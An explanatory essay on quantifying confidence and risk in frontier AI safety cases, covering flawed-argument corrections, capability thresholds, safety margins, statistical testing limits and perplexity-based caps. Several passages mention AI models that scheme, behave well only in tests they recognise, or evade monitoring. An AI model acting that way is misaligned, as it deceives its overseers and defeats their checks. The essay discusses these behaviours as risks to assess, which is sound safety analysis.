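Low confidence in a safety argument is not the same as a high risk of catastrophe. A model may be harmless even if the developer's reasons for thinking so are wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that connects the two. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

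An expert's calculation supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is eleven times the stated risk, and 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Reducing the expert's figure from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference on global catastrophic risks spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough for such a figure to mean much as an overall probability.

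The table shows the total risk for other values, always starting from one in a million if the argument is sound.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |

Bloomfield and Rushby give the same formula under the name "chain of confidence", so an assessor can insert the confidence calculated from the subclaims. Five independent subclaims, each held with 99% confidence, leave a 4.9% chance that the argument fails. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when the argument fails, the total risk is about 1 in 20,000. If only 90% confidence in each subclaim is justified, the total risk is about 1 in 2,400, roughly eight times higher.

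Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is one in a million, almost any alternative is higher, so correcting for a possible flaw in the argument raises the estimate. Widening an interval, by contrast, extends it in both directions. They accept that for ordinary estimates, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than stated. The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If a developer already puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of a flaw changes the estimate little.

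### Estimating the chance and the cost of a flaw

Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 1 in 16,000, but they used a statistical model to estimate that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this estimate as a lower bound for the rate of serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Some retractions are for misconduct, though most are for honest mistakes.

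They get a better estimate by dividing the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate, so

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations).

For a cyber safety case, the theory might be that puzzle scores predict success in real attacks. The model would be the choice of attackers, tasks and safeguards, and the calculations would include the software that scores the tests. If a reader puts the chances that these three are sound at 98%, 95% and 99%, the chance that at least one is flawed is nearly 8%.

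Calculation errors are common even where the stakes are high. Hospital studies suggest that 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. A sample of papers in two leading journals had errors in about 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate for risk analysts. At that rate, an analysis with a hundred independent calculations has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake, although many mistakes would not affect the conclusion.

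A 1% chance of a flaw looks optimistic for an AI safety case, since METR has already found one of Anthropic's risk arguments inadequate, though one failure among a handful of reviews can't establish a rate.

The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. A reader could start from the risk they would have assumed without the argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts estimated that certain new abilities in AI models would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major epidemic. Suppose a developer argues that its model lacks those abilities and puts the added risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the total added risk is about 1 in 8,000. This probably overstates the risk from a single model, because the experts' estimate covered all models.

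### Adding an independent argument

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that some chance of a flaw always remains, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both will be flawed one time in 10,000. Suppose the risk is one in a thousand when every argument offered is flawed. Flaws then add one in 100,000 to the total risk with a single argument, and one in 10 million with two.

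A second argument helps much less if it shares assumptions with the first. Suppose that when the first is flawed, the second is also flawed 20% of the time. Both are then flawed one time in 500, and flaws add two in a million to the risk. That is twenty times as much as with independent arguments, but still a fifth as much as with a single argument.

A developer might argue both that a model lacks a dangerous ability and that safeguards would stop anyone from using it. These arguments use different evidence, but both may depend on the same list of attackers, the same test software or the same assumption that nobody can steal the model. An outside team that builds its own list and runs its own tests would reduce the doubt that comes from these shared assumptions and tools more than a second argument from the developer's staff would.

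Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the dispute over whether the Large Hadron Collider could cause a disaster, and concluded that the risk was larger than the official estimates. They did not necessarily think the collider was dangerous, since a risk can be many times an extremely small estimate and still be very small.

### The case against putting numbers on confidence

Other safety engineers doubt that confidence in an argument should be given a number at all. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods of quantifying it, all older than the one Bloomfield and Rushby published in 2025. They altered the inventors' examples to see whether the results remained plausible, and found counterexamples for nine methods. For the other three, they had no worked example suitable for a fair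 test.

Several methods let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one example with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with evidence that it was not under control. The score for the top-level claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08. The score depended heavily on an arbitrary choice about how to count hazards.

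Another method calculated confidence in a system's safety from confidence that engineers had removed two known hazards and confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Reducing confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89% to 86%. Someone who completely distrusts the list should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

Graydon and Holloway also worry that readers may trust a figure such as 86% more than the word "high", even when the evidence for both is equally poor. Many of the methods' inventors did not explain how to use the result, so a reader couldn't tell whether 80% was enough to put a system into service. There was also little evidence that the methods work. In one experiment with 31 master's students, the method's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' repeated answers differed from each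 other. This agreement is encouraging, but the same data had helped to set the method's parameters.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject most of these examples before calculating confidence, because they first reject any argument with a subclaim they do not believe. One such subclaim is that a hazard list is complete when it has almost no chance of being so. For the less extreme version, with 90% confidence in the treatment of the known hazards and 85% confidence that the list is complete, their method multiplies the two and gives 76.5%. They consider the arbitrary grouping of hazards contrived, because dividing one body of evidence into smaller pieces should reduce confidence in each piece.

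The reply works well against the extreme examples but less well for moderate doubts, because reviewers must decide whether to believe a claim before anyone calculates a probability, and they may be overconfident at that stage too. Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that one weak subclaim among many has little effect on their averages. A reader can guard against this by checking the confidence in every claim, not just the top-level claim.

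Confidence expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. With numbers, two people can at least see where they disagree. But this supports stating judgements numerically more than it supports any particular rule for combining them.

Bloomfield and Rushby also support their method with worked examples, so Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence has not been met. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system give similar figures, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. AI developers could begin the first two checks now by giving the same evidence to several teams. The third would take many systems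 and many years.

### What frontier AI safety cases lack

Feakins and colleagues accept arguments without numbers, but find that AI safety cases often omit the work that should come before the argument. Engineers in older industries first identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and try to remove each hazard or reduce its risk. They keep a log of the hazards and assign someone to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The safety case then explains and justifies those decisions.

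Feakins and colleagues compare this with an aircraft engine. Testers check that an engine survives a collision with a bird, but it is safe mainly because of decisions its designers made much earlier. A safety case for an AI model based only on final tests shows only that the testers found nothing wrong. The evidence corresponding to the engine's design would include what the developer left out of the training data, how it changed the training in response to known dangers, and how it will respond to problems after release.

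Feakins and colleagues also find the definition of a hazard unsettled. One influential proposal limits hazards to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes that threshold. Without an agreed answer, two developers could report the same confidence in safety while covering different dangers.

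These omissions limit the meaning of any confidence figure, because the calculation doesn't account for hazards missing from the safety case, just as reactor studies didn't account for scenarios they had left out. One reply is that engineering methods may not transfer well to AI, because developers can't predict a model's abilities from its design as engineers can predict an engine's performance. Feakins and colleagues agree that many quantitative methods may work poorly for AI, but keeping a hazard log and naming a person responsible for each risk don't require such predictions.

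### How developers word their conclusions

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk from misalignment in words, and raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty. The formula from Ord and colleagues shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose "very low" means one in 100,000 and "low" means one in 1,000. If the company is 80% confident in the argument for "very low", and the risk is "low" if that argument is wrong, the average risk is about one in 4,800, over twenty times the figure for "very low". These values are invented, and readers who assume different ones will draw different conclusions from the report.

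Developers' numbers often measure something narrower than the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, for example, is a claim about capability. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures describe how often models misbehaved in tests. They can support a claim about risk only with an argument that models behave similarly in use.

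Barrett and colleagues propose that developers define "unacceptable" by stating the probability of losing more than a given number of lives or billions of dollars. Decision-makers would see this definition beside separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the agreement among outside experts. A low rating for the argument would then still be visible even if the estimated risk was tiny.

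### Whether developers will make high-assurance cases

Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt considers safety cases bad for clear thinking and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues share the worry about documents that merely confirm a decision, but think a proper safety case organises evidence. Greenblatt also doubts whether developers will ever make high-assurance cases, which are auditable arguments that a very capable model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

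Such a case would have to show that even the most capable governments could not steal the model, and that the model was not hiding harmful aims. The second claim is especially hard to support with tests. To lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a model is scheming from 5% to 0.5%, the evidence would have to be more than ten times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is much weaker evidence, because a scheming model would behave well too. Evidence from the model's internals, or safeguards that work even if it is scheming, might do more to support the case.

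Competition also makes it hard for a developer to stop work until it has a convincing safety case. It could fall years behind, and a relatively careful company might decide that stopping would leave the most powerful models to less careful ones. Regulation or an agreement among developers could weaken these reasons to continue. Without either, a company might release a model even though its safety case had failed. An honest estimate of a 5% risk would then be more useful to outsiders than a polished argument that the risk is 0.1%.

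## Risk thresholds and safety margins

Judging whether a 5% or a 0.1% risk is too high requires a threshold, but AI developers seldom state theirs as a probability. Most describe the model capabilities that would make stronger safeguards necessary.

### Capability thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four such thresholds. A model crosses the one for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use them. It crosses the one for new weapons if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The third threshold covers systems with enough access and autonomy to plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. The fourth covers AI that fully automates research or dramatically accelerates it.

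The main number in these definitions is the doubling in the research threshold, which a company can cross by making as much progress in one year as it otherwise would in two. In the policy's example, ordinary progress multiplies effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) by nine in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 81. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that all leading developers make "a strong argument" that the danger is contained. It does not specify how probable containment must be, and it will not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

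Earlier versions of the policy were firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The first version also had a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the right size. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, a model could go without stronger safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Uncertainty about how large a margin should be is usually a reason to choose a generous one, but Anthropic stopped specifying a size. When it dropped the buffer, though, it also began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from the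 threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists comparable frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of November 2025. OpenAI's framework had two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". xAI's set numerical limits on test results, such as a dishonesty rate below 50% on a particular benchmark, but did not specify how much risk a given score implied.

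### The EU rule on safety margins

The European Union's rules deal more directly with error. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to comply with part of the AI Act. It is voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's chapter on safety and security far more demanding than current industry practice.

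Developers who sign the code define measurable tiers for each major risk, based mainly on what models can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developers choose how to use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but they must justify their choice and include a safety margin. The margin must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. For assessments, the code's examples are "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments".

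A developer who follows this wording has to consider how often such assessments have been wrong. But the code sets no minimum margin and lets developers express a risk in words such as "moderate", so a developer could comply by writing a paragraph of explanation. The developer does have to describe to the EU's AI Office the margin and the conditions under which its case for proceeding would no longer hold.

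Another provision could supply some of the missing record. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, and they may give a range or a probability distribution. The AI Office receives these estimates unredacted. If developers gave intervals with stated confidence levels, the office could count how often the actual date fell outside them and, after a few years, use that count to set the margins.

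### Numerical limits borrowed from other industries

A complete risk threshold has to specify a harm, a probability and a period. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no acceptable probability. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that developers specify both the harm and its acceptable probability. A developer might, for example, limit how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Because estimates of such risks are unreliable, the paper recommended using these limits to choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those.

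Proposals of this kind usually refer to the figures used in aviation and nuclear power.

| Field | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | about 1 in a billion per flight hour | each kind of system failure that would cause a catastrophe |
| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | serious damage to the core |
| British industrial safety | 1 in 10,000 per year | the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public |
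| British industrial safety | 1 in a million per year | a risk of death low enough to be broadly acceptable |

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a much stricter limit for human extinction caused by AI, 1 in 100 million per year.

The aviation figure is easy to misuse. Regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which system failures caused about a tenth. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures of that severity and divided the allowance among them:

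0.000001 × 0.1 / 100 = 1 in a billion.

The limit for all systems together is therefore a hundred times higher, at 1 in 10 million per hour. An AI regulator who copied the smaller number would have to decide whether it applied to each danger, each model or the whole industry. If 50 models each carried a separate risk of one in a million per year, the combined risk would be 1 in 20,000 per year. The harms also differ in severity. An air crash may kill a few hundred people and a damaged reactor core may kill nobody, while some AI scenarios involve millions of deaths.

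### Median, percentile or mean

A threshold of 1 in 100,000 per year is still incomplete, because the risk estimate compared with it is a range. The regulator could require the median to be below the threshold, or the mean, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. It could also require this of an upper percentile such as the 97.5th, the top of a 95% interval.

Take again the safety case with a median risk of one in a million and a 95% interval of a factor of ten each way. If the errors follow a normal curve on the logarithmic scale (a lognormal curve), one standard uncertainty is ln 10 / 1.96, or 1.17 in natural logarithms. The mean is then

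one in a million × exp(1.17² / 2) = 2 in a million.

The table also shows the results after widening the interval with Shlyakhter's correction. For the means in the last two columns, any part of the curve above 100% risk counts as 100%.

| What the threshold applies to | Lognormal | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 97.5th percentile | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 74 |
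| Mean | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 100 |

A median rule does not account for overconfidence, because widening the interval does not move the median. At a threshold of 1 in 50,000, the case passes on all three measures if the stated interval is sound, but only on the median if u = 1.

There is a good argument for using the mean. If a regulator believes the distribution, the mean is the probability of a catastrophe in the coming year, and adding up the means for all approved models gives the expected number of catastrophes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares mean values with its guidelines when a plant owner asks to change a licence.

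With heavy tails, however, the mean depends almost entirely on the most extreme possibilities. At the high end of the u = 1 curve, a risk ten times as high is about one-sixth as likely but counts ten times as much in the average. Each further power of ten therefore adds more to the mean than the one before, and the mean would be infinite if risks were not capped at 100%. Even with the cap, more than half of the mean comes from a chance of about 1 in 8,000 that the yearly risk is above 10%. Showing that the risk cannot exceed 10% would lower the mean from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 20,000, and showing that it cannot exceed 1% would lower it to 1 in 37,000.

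Rules based on expected harm have the same weakness, because expected harm is the mean risk multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the expected toll is 2 deaths a year with the lognormal curve, about 90 with u = 1 and about 10,000 with u = 3. No test of the model can show which curve is right that far into the tail, so the choice of curve would matter more than the developer's evidence.

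A percentile rule is less sensitive to the extreme tail, but it ignores everything beyond the chosen percentile. Suppose two models each have a 2% chance of being far more dangerous than expected. In that event, one has a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 and the other 1 in 5. If they are otherwise alike, their 97.5th percentiles are the same. A regulator could add a second condition, such as a less than 0.1% chance of a yearly risk above 1 in 100. The example would meet this condition with u = 1, where the chance is 0.07%, but not with the curve Bailey fitted to particle physics, where it is 0.4%.

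### What testing alone supports

Direct tests avoid assumptions about tails, but they can't support very small probabilities without very many trials. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. If a red team makes 3,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and never succeeds, the success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If hostile users then make a million similar attempts, up to 1,000 could succeed. To support an upper bound of one in a million, the red team would need about three million attempts without a success.

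Attempts are also rarely independent. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 100 ideas with 30 variations each, and all variations on an idea succeed or fail together, n is really 100 and the bound is 3%. The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, examined this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aircraft control software must cause no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support that limit at 95% confidence. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

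Littlewood and Strigini also considered what an assessor with almost no prior knowledge should expect after a successful test. If all failure rates are equally plausible beforehand, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if an assessor starts with little knowledge of a system's failure rate, a year without failure gives only a 50% chance of a second such year. The paper concludes that tests can justify belief in an extremely low failure rate only if the assessor already had strong reasons to believe in it.

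Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues helped to develop, lets an assessor use such reasons without inventing a complete probability distribution. The assessor states a single belief, for example 90% confidence that the chance of failure per trial is at most one in a million. Many distributions are compatible with this belief, and the assessor uses whichever gives the worst result after the system completes n trials without a failure. That distribution puts the other 10% of the probability on a failure rate of about 1/n, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough that a system would fairly often pass all n trials.

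Given this belief, the chance of failure on the next trial is at most about 1 in 25,000 after 1,000 trials without a failure. Before the trials, the bound was only about 1 in 10. About 40,000 failure-free trials would lower it to 2 in a million. Without the belief, it would take 1.5 million failure-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that.

This result still depends on the assessor's 90% confidence. If only 50% was justified, the result after 1,000 trials is 1 in 3,600, about seven times worse. Overconfidence has a much smaller effect here than it had on the mean, because the trials have already made very high failure rates implausible. But the method needs trials that resemble real use, which nobody can run for a catastrophe.

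### Ways to build in a margin

The simplest safety margin is to set the trigger below the dangerous level. In the cyber example, where the apprentice solves 30% of the puzzles, a developer could require the top of the 95% interval for a model's score to be below 30%. With 50 puzzles and the stated sampling error, a model could solve at most nine (18%) and still pass. With u = 1, the limit falls to six (12%). Using 200 puzzles would raise the u = 1 limit to 19%, so a developer can offset the correction by testing more, though poor elicitation would still bias every score.

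If a risk threshold applies to an upper percentile of the risk estimate, a developer can meet it more easily by reducing uncertainty, but also by understating it. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the correction for overconfidence.

Outside reviewers can find dangers that the developer omitted, which a lower trigger can't do. Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers see a nearly complete report, must have no financial interest in the company, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic may also arrange reviews in other cases, as it has with METR. However, review doesn't establish how large the margin should be, and reviewers may share the developer's assumptions.

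Staged deployment limits harm while evidence accumulates. The European Commission's code gives the example of opening a model to vetted users first and widening access as monitoring results come in. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a reason to widen access slowly. After a stage without incidents, the chance that the next stage will also have none is 50% if it involves the same amount of use and 9% if it involves ten times as much. Both figures are based on almost no prior knowledge of the system, so they are pessimistic for a well-understood one.

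Staged release works best when minor incidents give warning of serious ones. It can't help if the first serious incident is the catastrophe, and a developer can't reverse a stage in which anyone could download the model. Staged release also comes too late for dangers inside the company, such as sabotage of research, which can arise before any release.

### Acting on expected results

A developer can also act before a threshold has visibly been crossed. The EU code requires developers to take measures if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. Anthropic's research threshold likewise applies whether the company observes doubled progress or only expects it.

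On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about a trend.

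The company had reason not to wait for observations. It acknowledged in its filing to investors that much of the evidence came from "lagging indicators", and that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. Such a delay can matter because, on the figures in the company's policy, the old sixfold buffer would last about ten months at ninefold progress a year and about five months at the doubled rate of 81-fold a year.

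A developer that acts on a forecast is also exposed to the forecast's errors. Many past forecasts of AI abilities were too low, so a developer that waits until a forecast predicts a crossing may still act late. If a forecast is too high, the developer takes precautions early, which usually does less harm and is easier to reverse. Zinner notes that outsiders can't judge Anthropic's forecast, because the filing does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. The announcement did not stop development. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and its plans at this threshold include closer monitoring of its own AI development, stronger security and outside review. It is unclear whether the rule on outside review now applies to current models, since it refers to models that have themselves crossed the threshold.

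### Perplexity as a yardstick

A margin is easier to enforce if everyone can measure the distance to the limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure based on how well a model predicts text. A model's perplexity is 2 if it gives the words that come next a typical probability of one half, and it falls as prediction improves. Developers track its logarithm, the loss, during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

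*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what those capabilities will be, and thinks current tests may miss them. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Setting such a limit would not require estimating a tiny probability of catastrophe, but someone would still have to judge how much danger a given perplexity implies.

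Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called the loss an excellent research tool, but one of the three drawbacks he saw in using it for a limit is that it does not register progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

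Developers could also game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. A limit on pretraining would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

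Limits on loss per token are also hard to apply across companies. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 units. If one model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.68 per token would stop the second model and allow the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would also need to test their models on the same text.

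Perplexity may still be useful as one of several measures. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that it misses at least half of the picture, but wants every leading developer to publish it, even if at first it can only be used to track each company's own progress. OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly over those three years, mostly through later stages of training.

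Progress of that kind would gradually use up a margin based on perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated from freely downloadable models that abilities at a fixed perplexity grow 52% as fast as the best models improve overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If so, a cap would at most halve the pace, and a margin of one year's normal progress would last about two years. Widened with u = 1, the interval runs from about 25% to 109%, so the data would not rule out a cap having no effect. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

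### The case against large margins

A large safety margin can lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year through medical research, and a catastrophe would kill ten million people. If only expected deaths count, releasing the model is worthwhile when the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. In the running example, release would cause an expected 20 deaths a year with the lognormal curve, about 900 with u = 1 and about 100,000 with u = 3. It would therefore save lives on balance in the first two cases but not in the third.

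Forecasts of benefits deserve the same scrutiny, because developers have as much reason to overstate benefits as to understate risks. If the model would actually save 500 lives a year, the release also fails with u = 1. A delay also loses only the benefits the model would have brought in that time. Six months of further testing would mean that 500 of the 1,000 lives are not saved, while a catastrophe could be permanent. If the regulator keeps asking for evidence that nobody can produce, the delay becomes a ban and this reply is weaker.

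Very cautious rules may also stop influencing developers' behaviour. If a developer improved its safeguards enough to cut the median risk from one in a million to one in a billion, with the same tenfold interval, the mean with u = 3 would fall only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 700, and the model would still fail a threshold of 1 in 10,000. When every model fails whatever its developer does, companies have no reason to improve, and officials will probably start granting exceptions. A less extreme correction would avoid this, as would a series of thresholds with increasingly demanding measures. Anthropic's policy mentions possible earlier thresholds that trigger milder versions of its safeguards.

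Safety margins also slow down the developers who keep them, which could leave less careful companies in the lead. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for abandoning an unconditional commitment, and adds that a company that paused alone could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

This forecast about competitors may well be true, but it comes from a company that profits from continuing. It is a better argument for rules that bind every developer than for smaller safety margins. Anthropic itself recommends such rules, and it promises to delay work if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Many precautions would also slow a developer only a little. It can monitor its internal systems more closely or invite outside testers without stopping its research. The argument about competitors is strongest against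 long pauses by a single company.

### When widening changes the decision

Widening an interval changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the old upper limit and the new one. In the running example, where the rule uses the 97.5th percentile, setting u = 1 changes the decision only for thresholds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 11,000. With u = 3, that range extends to 1 in 74. A regulator who would tolerate a yearly risk of 1 in 10 can therefore accept the case without settling how overconfident the developer was. One who insists on 1 in 10 million has to reject it, because even the median estimate is above that limit.

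The same is true of test scores. A model that solves two of the 50 puzzles passes with or without the correction, and one that solves 20 fails either way. The correction matters for a model that solves seven, eight or nine. The developer could then run more puzzles if the main doubt is sampling error, or have an outside team test the model if it is poor elicitation.

A precise correction adds little when a safeguard is cheap and easy to remove, because a developer should probably adopt it at a risk of 1 in 100,000 as readily as at 1 in 10,000. The size of the correction matters most for expensive or irreversible steps, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. If the safety case for such a step passes with u = 1 but fails with u = 3, the decision depends on the choice of u, which past errors in physics and population forecasts can't settle. A developer could release the model through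 its own interface first and keep the option of withdrawing it.
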